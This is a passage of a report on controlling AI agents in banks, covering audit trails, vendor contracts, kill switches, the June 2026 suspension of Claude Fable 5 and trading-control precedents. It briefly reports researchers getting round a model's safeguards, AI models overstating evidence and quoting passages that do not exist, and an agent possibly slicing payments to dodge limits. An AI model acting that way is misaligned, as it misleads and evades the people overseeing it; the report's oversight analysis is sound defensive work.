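Banks will also want to use AI to read the logs. In tests by Dai and colleagues, AI models working from the records identified the fault in 74% to 91% of one set of runs, so they are useful for narrowing a search. They were much worse at judging their own evidence. They overstated the share that was independently supported by 18 to 55 percentage points, and 4% to 15% of the passages they quoted did not appear in the material. A person should therefore open every entry the AI cites before the bank relies on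 its answer.

### Letting an outsider choose

The best test of an audit trail is to have someone outside the team pick a past action and see whether the firm can reconstruct it within a set time. For INV-07, an internal auditor could pick a payment. The auditor should use the payment system's list rather than the agent's log, because the log may be missing some payments.

Five payments would make a reasonable first test:

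- one from last week, chosen at random
- one that a person refused
- one that involved several agents
- one from before the last change of model
- one close to the end of the retention period

For each, the team has to produce the ten fields, the links to other agents and the documents the agent read. The auditor then checks the answer against the payment and approval systems.

EthicAI, a British firm that assesses companies' AI controls, told the FSB that a firm should be able to establish within minutes who is responsible for a given type of agent action. A full reconstruction can take longer, but if SUP-02 has changed other suppliers' account numbers and INV-07 pays them £40,000 a day, each day of investigation costs the bank another £40,000. Banks in the EU also have to notify their supervisor of a major technology incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A four-hour limit on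 full reconstruction would leave time to write the notification.

Zhao and colleagues propose a harder version, which they have not yet tried. Testers would plant known violations, keep a complete copy of the records, then delete fields or whole entries from the log and sign it again so that it looks intact. They would score investigators on correct findings, false accusations, time, and whether the investigators recognise when the surviving records are insufficient to answer a question. If the approver's name is missing, an investigator should get full marks for reporting that and fail for filling in the most likely name from the staff directory.

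EthicAI also wants assurance reports to show what the assessors examined as well as what they concluded. The auditor's report should therefore list the entries behind each answer, and any gaps. For example, the team might reconstruct four of the five payments in three hours but be unable to show who refused the fifth, because the approval system deletes refusals after 30 days. The bank should then extend that period and, once the change has been in place for more than 30 days, let the auditor pick another refused payment.

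## Agents and models supplied by other companies

A bank that buys its agent has to ask the company that runs it to add a missing field to the log or extend the retention period. That company may in turn depend on several others. McKenzie (2026) warns in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems that they did not design and cannot see into.

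### From the bank to the cloud host

Suppose the bank had bought its invoice agent, INV-07, instead of building it. A software vendor runs the agent, which calls a language model at each step. A model provider developed the model, and the vendor reaches it through a cloud host, which rents out the computers. A common arrangement divides control and knowledge among these four firms as follows.

| Company | What it can stop | Logs it holds | What it learns first |
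|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | The agent's access to the bank's data and payment system | Payment orders and approvals | Wrong payments, when suppliers complain |
| Software vendor | The agent, for one client or for all | The agent's instructions, steps and use of tools | Bad updates, and errors at several clients |
| Model provider | The model, for some customers or for all | Requests to the model and its replies, often only briefly | Faults in the model, misuse and government orders |
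| Cloud host | The computers, and access to models through its platform | Logins, traffic and outages | Hardware and network failures |

After a wrong payment, the bank needs the vendor's log most, because it shows where the agent found the account number. The model provider's copy is a poor substitute. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company requires customer data for that model to be kept for 30 days, to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. In the INV-07 fraud, the supplier complained exactly 30 days after the payment. A provider that kept data for only 30 days might delete its copy that day, and it may have no duty to share the copy in any case.

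### Finding agents inside purchased products

The FSB's June draft describes large international banks that sort purchased AI by whether they customise it, use it as supplied, or receive it inside a wider product. AI inside a wider product is the easiest to miss, because the bank bought the product for another purpose, such as accounting. These banks check vendors' release notes for AI features they have not approved, and their contracts require vendors to notify them of such features.

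Release notes may arrive on the same day as the feature, so the contract should also require the vendor to deliver new AI features switched off. Before turning one on, the bank should ask whether the feature can take actions or only suggest them, which login it uses, whose model it runs on and who hosts that model.

The answers belong in the bank's inventory of agents. If six vendors use the same provider's model, the bank could lose six services at once, even though its list of suppliers looks diverse.

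### What the contract should contain

EU law already sets some of the terms of a contract with a supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), covers a wide range of financial firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms. It has applied since 17 January 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *DORA*. Its rules on suppliers cover digital services in general, so they normally apply to an agent that a vendor runs online.

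DORA requires certain terms in every contract with an outside technology supplier, and more if the service supports a "critical or important function", one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. Sending customers' payments almost certainly qualifies, while paying for office equipment probably doesn't. AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, lists the basic terms in plain language, and Advisera's *Article 30* reproduces the full wording.

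| Subject | What the bank should ask for | What DORA already requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The vendor stops the agent within minutes of a call, at any hour, and confirms that its sub-agents have stopped | A right to end the contract; no right to pause an agent |
| Logs | Every step the agent took for the bank, within an hour of a request | Return of the bank's data when the contract ends; for critical functions, inspection and audit rights |
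| Model changes | Notice and time to test before a planned change; same-day notice of an emergency change | For critical functions, notice of developments that could materially affect the service |
| Incidents | Notice within hours, including when the same fault appears at another client | Help with incidents, free or at a price agreed beforehand |
| Subcontractors | The names of the model provider and cloud host, and notice before either changes | For critical functions, a statement of whether the vendor may subcontract and on what conditions |
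| Leaving | Data and logs that other software can read | For critical functions, a transition period during which the vendor continues the service |

A bank could have a contract that complies with DORA and still be unable to make the vendor stop an agent. A right to end the contract is no substitute for a kill switch, because with a 90-day notice period it would not stop an agent that is making wrong payments now.

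The vendor can also promise only what its own suppliers allow. If the model provider is allowed to change the model without warning, the vendor cannot honestly offer the bank 30 days' notice of changes. The bank should ask which terms the vendor has agreed with the provider and the host.

The contract should define incidents to include harm to customers and actions outside the agent's permissions, as well as outages. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer, who told American Banker that some vendor contracts need complete rewriting, gave the example of a collections agency that uses AI to contact a bank's customers. If the contract defines an incident only as an outage, the agency does not have to tell the bank when customers complain or when the AI changes its message, because the service is running normally.

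The United States relies on guidance instead. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance on third-party relationships for the banks they supervise. It covers the whole relationship, from planning and choosing a supplier to ending the contract. A bank remains responsible for any activity it outsources. Unlike the April 2026 model guidance, the joint guidance covers purchased agents, because it is not limited to particular technologies, but it does not specifically require a kill switch.

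### A stop on the bank's own side

Even with a good contract, the bank may not be able to reach the vendor when it needs to, so it needs a way to stop the agent by itself. If the purchased INV-07 can make payments only through the bank's own gateway, the duty manager can block it without the vendor's help, and the bank keeps its own record of the agent's requests. DORA already requires firms to design network connections that they can cut instantly to keep a problem from spreading, and a bank could cut off a faulty agent in the same way.

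Cutting the connection works less well when the vendor does the whole job on its own systems. Suppose a vendor's collections agent receives a file of 5,000 customers from a bank each morning and sends 500 messages an hour. If the bank finds a fault at 9 a.m. and cuts the connection, the agent can keep working through that file for up to ten hours.

The bank could instead release customer records to the agent in batches of 500. Cutting the connection would then end new messages within an hour, unless the agent can also send reminders to customers from earlier batches. The bank would still need the vendor to be able to stop the agent, but the batches would limit the damage if the vendor is slow.

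### When Claude models disappeared in June 2026

A provider or a government can also switch off a model that the bank wants to keep using. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June (10:21 p.m. in London), the company received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

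British and American users both lost access to the most advanced Claude models, but Anthropic's other models remained available everywhere. FIN.'s *BoE suggests AI “kill switch” needed* instead describes this as the United States cutting off the UK from the most advanced models.

The order cited national security, but the letter gave no details. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. This account comes from the company the order restricted. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos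 Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. A group of US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, but other partners were still waiting when the controls ended.

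How long a firm waited to regain access also depended on how it reached the model. *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (Palyekar, 2026) reports that, on the first evening, Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds then waited longer than Anthropic's direct customers to get Fable 5 back. A bank whose vendor used one of those clouds could have heard about the order after Anthropic, the cloud provider and the vendor, and been among the last to recover.

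The reported effects on firms were modest. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that cyber and technology companies were frustrated and that cybersecurity experiments were cut short. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few firms could have come to depend on it. A similar order against a model that banks had used for a year would probably do far more damage.

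Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8 model instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance. A bank should therefore retest an agent before reconnecting it to a restored model, and its log should show which model answered each request.

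Choosing another American provider would not remove this risk. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A bank also cannot easily predict the next order, because governments have no agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be before they act. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker can use it and how easy it is to find.

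Firms may still get some warning before they lose access to a model. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March. That gave Anthropic's customers a reason to test their fallback three months before they needed it, whether or not the two disputes were connected.

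### Rehearsing the loss of a vendor

DORA requires an exit strategy for every digital service that supports a critical or important function. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the strategy must cover a supplier's failure, a decline in quality, disruption and the end of the contract. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) also requires firms to document an exit plan for each of these contracts and test it periodically.

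DORA's transition period helps a bank leave a vendor in an orderly way, but no vendor could have kept supplying Fable 5 after the June order, whatever its contract required. A bank needs one plan for changing vendors over several months and another for losing a model suddenly. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to consider how far they had integrated such models into their tools and what they needed to do about business continuity.

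| Fallback for a lost model | Would it have helped in June? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same provider | Yes, because Anthropic's other models stayed available | Fails if the provider loses all its models |
| Another provider's model | Yes | May share a cloud host with the first, or face a similar order |
| A downloadable model on the bank's own computers | Yes, and no provider could switch it off remotely | The bank has to secure, maintain and test it |
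| Staff | Yes, for small volumes | Too slow for a busy agent |

Suppose INV-07 handles 300 invoices a day and staff can process 100. The June suspension covered 12 full working days, which would have left 2,400 invoices unpaid. If a backup model could have safely processed another 150 a day, the backlog would have been 600.

The bank could check whether the backup is safe by giving both models 200 old invoices, 20 of them with a wrong account number. If the main model flags 19 of the 20 and the backup flags 12, the backup can still draft payments, but a person should check every account number. The bank has to run this test before it loses the main model, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another.

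The bank should also rehearse losing the vendor altogether. Staff could block the agent at the gateway for a morning and run the fallback. They should separately ask the vendor for last month's logs and try to search them without the vendor's software, because files that only that software can open will be of little use after the contract ends.

### What vendors can reasonably refuse

Vendors have legitimate reasons to resist some of these demands. Detailed logs and remote controls can help an attacker, and a shared log may contain other clients' data. An agent's instructions may be much of what the vendor sells, so the vendor will not want to give them to a bank that could build its own version. A vendor with 400 clients also can't keep an old model running for each client that prefers it, or let one client shut down a service that the others need.

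These reasons don't justify refusing a bank the record of its own agent's actions, because the vendor can hide its instructions and still show which account number the agent read. They also don't justify refusing to stop one client's agent. A vendor that can suspend a client for not paying its bills can surely suspend that client's agent on request.

DORA lets a bank and its vendor agree on another form of assurance if the bank's inspection would affect other clients' rights. The FSB suggests standard disclosures about a model or system, outside certification and independent auditors, all of which let the vendor keep some information confidential. But it notes that these disclosures are generally not designed for finance. They may cover how a vendor built an agent but not how a bank can connect it safely, so they can't replace a test of the kill switch.

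Supervisors do not accept a vendor's refusal as an excuse. Under DORA, a financial firm remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations when it uses a supplier. The FSB's draft advises a firm that can't get enough information to compensate with more testing, closer human oversight or lower-risk uses. Warranties and indemnities can also help, although an indemnity only compensates the firm after a loss. If these measures together don't reduce the risk to a level the firm accepts, it may decide not to use the product.

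This position is hard on banks, which must answer for systems they can't fully inspect. But the bank chooses the vendor and decides what the agent may access. If the contract made the vendor responsible instead, a bank could avoid responsibility for its riskiest agents by outsourcing them.

### Small firms with little bargaining power

A large bank can refuse to sign until the vendor changes its terms, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard contract or go elsewhere. More competition among vendors would help, but not soon enough for a small firm that is buying an agent now. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, published a paper in November on supplier choice in AI and cloud computing for financial firms, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026).

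A small firm can share the cost of checking a vendor. The FSB's draft supports pooled audits, in which several clients pay for one inspection. It also cites a British model for dividing responsibility for AI between firms and suppliers, which a small firm could use as a ready-made list of questions. The Art of Service, a compliance publisher, notes that under DORA a microenterprise (fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets) may agree with its supplier that an independent party will exercise the microenterprise's inspection and audit rights.

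The easiest protection is to give the agent less power, because the firm doesn't have to negotiate this with the vendor. An investment adviser with eight staff could let a purchased agent draft payments but not give it the bank login, so that a person has to send each one. At four minutes each, 15 payments a day would take an hour of staff time. If the agent fails or its model becomes unavailable, the adviser can still pay its bills.

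## How kill switches became law in algorithmic trading

A small adviser can keep its bank login away from an agent, but a firm that trades shares by computer has to let software send orders. In algorithmic trading, a program decides details such as an order's price, size and timing. It is the one part of finance where the power to stop a system and the record of what it did were once good practice and are now required by formal rules.

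### A rule drafted before the crash

In January 2010 the SEC proposed Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It was worried about "naked" access, in which a broker lets customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no checks on the way. On 6 May, US financial markets fell more than 5% within minutes and recovered shortly afterwards, an event now known as the flash crash. The SEC adopted the rule that November, largely as proposed. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites the crash as further evidence of how fast prices can move.

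The SEC feared that an algorithm could malfunction and, for example, send 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice, it would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

People can't react fast enough to prevent that, so the rule requires checks before an order leaves the broker. The broker must reject orders that would break a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. It must control these checks itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify that they comply. The rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), does not mention a kill switch. Brokers had to comply with most of it by 14 July 2011 and with the rest by 30 November.

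### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, reconstructs the firm's failure on 1 August 2012 step by step.

Knight had rewritten part of its order router, the software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares of an order had been filled, and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

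From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

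When trading began, the eighth server switched on Power Peg. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the server bought 1,000 and then kept buying. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. After 45 minutes, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Senior staff at Knight saw the positions building up as the market opened, but they lost time deciding what to do. The trades were collecting in an account that also held positions from other sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from. Engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which switched on Power Peg there too.

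The market access rule had been in force for about a year. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls, mainly by listing them and confirming that they worked, and concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. The department did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send wrong orders.

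Knight paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013, without admitting or denying the findings, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's trading loss was 38 times the penalty, so the rule added little to the financial incentive to have a working kill switch. But the case showed other brokers that listing their controls would not protect them unless someone had also checked for missing ones.

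### What a working stop would have had to do

Knight Capital already had an automatic shutdown, but it covered only certain strategies of one trading group. The order router also needed one, at the last point before orders reached the market. A check there could have compared the shares going out with the shares customers had ordered and blocked the excess.

A limit on the total position would have caught the fault even if that check had failed. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to a system that could block orders. If the positions grew at an even pace to $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million in less than a second. At that pace, a $100 million limit, which would have set off fewer false alarms, would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds.

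Staff also needed to be allowed to disconnect the router before they understood the fault. The SEC found that they lacked clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". A written rule would have spared the engineers that decision. Their hesitation is understandable, because the router carried at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares and customers' orders would have needed another route.

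A kill switch could not have undone the trades Knight had already made. If the positions had built up at an even pace, a stop after one minute would still have left Knight with about $150 million of unwanted positions to close.

### The EU's kill functionality

The EU's 2014 markets directive, known as MiFID II, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls. A technical standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), sets out the details. It has applied since 3 January 2018, more than seven years after the flash crash.

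Article 12 requires a firm to be able to withdraw "any or all of its unexecuted orders" immediately in an emergency. The standard calls this "kill functionality". An unexecuted order is one that an exchange has received but not yet matched with a buyer or seller. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Without that record, it could not withdraw a faulty algorithm's orders while leaving the others in place.

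This is narrower than a kill switch in the usual sense. If Knight had cancelled its waiting orders, the router would have sent new ones, so the standard's other duties matter at least as much. The table applies those duties to Knight, although they did not exist in 2012 and never bound the firm.

| Duty in the EU standard | What it might have changed at Knight |
|---|---|
| A designated person reviews each material change before it goes live | The reviewer could have found the server with the old code |
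| After a set number of repeated executions, the system shuts off until a named person turns it back on | The router would probably have stopped within seconds |
| Monitoring software raises an alert within five seconds | Little, because staff saw the positions early |
| The firm can cancel all unexecuted orders | Waiting orders would have gone, but not the completed trades |
| The firm has arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and a policy on using the kill functionality | Staff would have had instructions for disconnecting the router |

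The standard also makes testing a legal duty, which the AI Act's article on the stop button does not. Firms must test new algorithms in an environment separate from live trading. Every year they must review and test their shutdown arrangements and check that their systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. During trading, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor the algorithm in real time.

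A firm must record what changed in each material update to its trading software, when it changed, who made the change and who approved it. High-frequency traders must also log every order as soon as they send it, along with the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision, and keep the log for five years. All firms covered by the standard must compare their trading logs with those of exchanges and brokers, much as a bank can check an agent's log against its payment system.

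### What supervisors have found since 2024

The UK kept the EU standard after leaving the EU, and its supervisors have provided the clearest evidence of how well such rules work. In May 2024, two UK supervisors fined Citigroup's London trading company over an error on 2 May 2022. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the morning of the error minute by minute.

A Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the quantity field, which created an order worth $444 billion. At 8:56 a pop-up showed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode the ones that could be overridden, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that showed a total of about $196 billion. Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion in all, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day. The trader noticed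 the mistake and cancelled the order at 9:10, after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion. Several European indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The cancel function worked, but it was the trader who had made the mistake who used it. Monitoring staff had 14 minutes to step in and didn't. The desk covering for absent colleagues failed to escalate 284 alerts. Another team's software filtered out all but eight, and its warning email went out at 9:31, after the trader had cancelled. Citigroup's London desk had no block on the total size of such orders, although the New York desk had had one since 2013.

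The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, treats the failings as worse because the authority had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. The authority fined Citigroup £33.9 million and the FCA fined it another £27.8 million, more in total than the bank lost on the trades. According to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers whose member advised the authority, this was the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Its earlier feedback set out supervisory expectations of the kind banks now face over agents, and could lead to a fine because a formal rule already backed it.

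Still, the controls prevented most of the possible damage, while Knight's router had no comparable limits. The algorithm sold about 0.3% of the mistaken order, partly because it was designed to sell slowly and partly because further checks suspended orders worth $163 billion.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate checks before orders left the firm, but the review found out-of-date policies, unsophisticated testing, controls with no clear owner, and compliance staff who did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge them. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) confirms that it required two firms to give formal assurances of improvement, known as attestations. The review's published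 findings do not mention the kill functionality, so they are better evidence about order limits than about emergency stops.

EU supervisors reached a similar result. In 2024 they reviewed firms' pre-trade controls after the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, where some of Citigroup's orders had executed. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) reports that most firms had such controls, but that practices often differed and were "not always robust". The briefing, which is not binding, tells firms to add up the small orders an algorithm sends and compare the total with the original order, a check that Knight's router had lost in 2005.

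Formal rules seem to have made the basic limits nearly universal, but they have done much less to ensure that someone sets those limits sensibly and responds to alerts.

### An agent that trades is already covered

An AI agent that trades shares for an investment firm normally falls under both the EU directive and its technical standard, although neither mentions AI. The test is whether a computer determines any part of an order beyond where to send it. ESMA considers that the rules still apply when a human signs off on the order.

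| What the agent does | Algorithmic trading under the EU rules? |
|---|---|
| Tells a trader about an opportunity; the trader sets and places the whole order by hand | No |
| Chooses only which exchange receives the order | No |
| Fills in the price and quantity; a trader clicks to approve | Yes |
| Decides what to buy and when, and sends the order | Yes |

A firm therefore remains subject to the trading rules even if it adds an approval point. It needs kill functionality, monitoring and order limits for the agents in both the third and fourth rows. ESMA notes, however, that AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act.

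In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 applies to the broker through which an order reaches the market, whether a person, a fixed program or an AI agent chose the order. If a hedge fund's agent trades through a broker, the broker has to check the agent's orders. The fund has no duties under this rule unless it is a broker itself.

Complying may be harder with an agent than with an ordinary algorithm. The EU standard requires development and testing methods that ensure an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". That is hard to show for an agent, which may respond differently to the same prices. ESMA suggests that firms consider a new test whenever they retrain or modify a machine-learning component, and warns that small changes can add up to a material one. If a model provider updates the model without notice, the firm may be unable to test the change first or record who approved it.

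The rules also cover only trading. If the same agent emails clients about their portfolios or corrects ledger entries, the kill functionality does not cover those actions, and the firm needs a separate way to stop them.

### What carries over to other agents

Trading orders are unusually easy to control. How far the trading rules would suit another agent depends on how closely its actions resemble orders.

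| | Trading algorithm | Invoice agent | Customer service agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of an action | Fixed fields: share, price, quantity | Fixed fields: account, amount | Messages, refunds, changes to records |
| Way out of the firm | A few connections to exchanges and brokers | A few payment systems | Email, chat, databases and payment systems |
| Can the firm take it back? | Until the order executes | Usually until the payment leaves | A refund perhaps, but not a message |
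| What a computer can check it against | The market price and the customer's order | The contract and the invoice | Often nothing reliable |
| Outside safeguard | Exchanges' order limits and trading halts | Sometimes the receiving bank | Usually none |

The invoice agent is much closer to the trading algorithm than to the customer service agent. A bank could apply most of the EU standard to it by changing a few words. The bank would set a maximum payment instead of a maximum order, and cancel unsent payments instead of unexecuted orders.

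The same duties would cover the customer service agent's refunds but miss much of the risk. A price limit works because an order can be compared with the market price, but there is no similar reference for a message that gives a customer wrong advice about a mortgage. The agent's mistakes are also harder to repair. Knight could close its unwanted positions at a loss, but a bank that has sent one customer's records to another cannot undo the disclosure.

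Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, far too fast for a person to stop it in time. An AI agent that answers customers or pays invoices usually works more slowly, so a duty manager who knows about a problem can limit the damage.

Several of the trading rules would suit almost any agent that can do serious harm:

- Automatic limits apply to the total as well as to each action. ESMA does not want traders to get past a block by slicing an order, and an agent could try the same with an £18,400 invoice.
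- Once a limit has shut the agent off, only a named person can turn it back on.
- The firm can trace every action to an agent and to a responsible person, so that it can stop the right one.
- The firm records who made and who approved each change to the agent.
- The firm can suspend a purchased agent without the vendor's consent. ESMA expects contracts for outsourced trading algorithms to give firms an "unconditional capacity to monitor, suspend, or terminate" the trading, which is more than DORA requires of technology contracts in general.

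The EU standard defines a stop as cancelling unexecuted orders, and this definition is the main thing that does not carry over to AI agents. It works for a system that only places orders, but an agent with access to email, a customer database and a payment system needs a stop on each. If a rule required only the cancellation of pending payments, the agent could still send email and use the database.

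## Whether the expectations will become formal rules

EU law began requiring trading firms to be able to cancel all their orders at once more than seven years after the flash crash of 2010. Outside trading, US and UK authorities have so far mostly chosen not to write rules for AI agents. Their reasons, and the pressure on them to reconsider, give some idea of what a bank should prepare for by the end of 2028.

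### The US agencies left agents out

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the model risk guidance that US banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that a footnote excludes generative AI and agents from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

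Under the exclusion, the guidance applies to a bank that scores loan applicants with a conventional statistical model, but stops applying if the bank replaces that model with an agent that decides for itself which documents to read. This is odd, because the bank then has less control over the process. An examiner could have tried to apply the 2011 guidance to the model inside an agent, because it did not exclude any technology, but the OCC has rescinded that guidance too.

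Banks still have to manage the agents. In the footnote's next sentence, quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, the agencies tell banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for anything the guidance does not cover. A bank with an invoice agent therefore has to decide how to stop it, but can't look up what its supervisor would consider adequate.

Including agents in the guidance might have made less difference than it seems. According to KPMG, the agencies will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance unless poor risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to a breach of the law. An examiner could easily make that link for an agent that sends large payments and has no kill switch, but would find it much harder for one that drafts letters.

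In April the agencies also said that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", covering banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request puts questions to the public and imposes no duties, but it is often the first step towards new guidance. ABA Banking Journal (2026), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, quoted a reaction welcoming the plan. There is no sign that the agencies had issued the request by early December. *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026), an August blog post from the software vendor CIMCON, reported that examiners were already asking banks of every size how they govern the AI that the existing guidance leaves out.

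The delay matters because the later steps are slow. Suppose the agencies publish the request in March 2027 and allow 60 days for comments. If they then take six months to draft guidance, consult on it for another 60 days and need four months to finish it, banks will receive the final text in about May 2028.

The examiners' framework that the OCC (2026) issued in November fills part of the gap. The OCC considers it more applicable to generative AI and agents than to conventional models, and expects to update it regularly. One of its six pillars is resilience, which includes a bank's ability to detect and contain an agent's failure while critical work continues. Documentation and auditability are a component of another pillar.

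The OCC's framework comes close to describing a kill switch. According to Morrison Foerster, it says that for more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank "may" document and test how it would contain and suspend the system. The word "may" makes this optional, but examiners can still ask about it. Newsroom America reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, though a sensible bank will do so before its next examination.

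### The UK authorities have doubts but no proposal

UK authorities have long held that their existing rules cover AI because those rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the finance ministry and the financial authorities, accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026) rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter dated 1 April that defended the Bank of England's flexible approach and promised that the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified".

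Three months later, in the speech of 30 June, Breeden sounded less comfortable. She said that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated ones may be needed. This was a smaller change than her words suggest, because the April letter had already promised to keep the approach under review. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, had also already asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

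Breeden did not propose a market-wide kill switch for trading either. The Bank is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out what might make trading agents act alike. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need a kill switch. Before making a rule, the authorities would have to find that markets do need one, design it, and agree on who may use it.

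Andrew Bailey's remarks in September also need careful reading. Popowicz's article is headlined "Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation", but the governor does not use the phrase "kill switch" in the passages quoted in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026). He calls for "rigorous model testing" before and after deployment, to ensure that "intervention is both possible and effective". The passages concern the most advanced models, which he describes as improving themselves, rather than the agents that a bank runs.

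Bailey also wrote that a more formal regulatory framework may emerge over time but is not the right place to start. *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (Harding, 2026) gives the same order of priorities. Bailey wants people to be able to intervene in powerful models, but it would be inaccurate for a bank to tell its board that he has announced a kill-switch requirement.

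The FCA has chosen to rely on its existing rules, mainly the senior managers regime and the consumer duty. It does not appear to have proposed a rule specifically requiring a kill switch or an audit trail for agents.

### Who wants rules, and what they would require

The most prominent call for rules in the US came from 26 state and territorial attorneys general, including a Republican, who wrote to the leaders of Congress on 23 September. The group, led by Letitia James of New York, warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system" (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). Pape contrasts their letter with the federal banking agencies' decision to leave agents out of their guidance.

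The letter contains five demands, which the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists:

- federal oversight of safety testing and standards
- government-led responses to incidents, with public findings
- safety decisions by experienced leaders who are free from pressure to maximise profit
- international cooperation to pace the development of AI
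- no federal law that overrides state AI laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce federal protections

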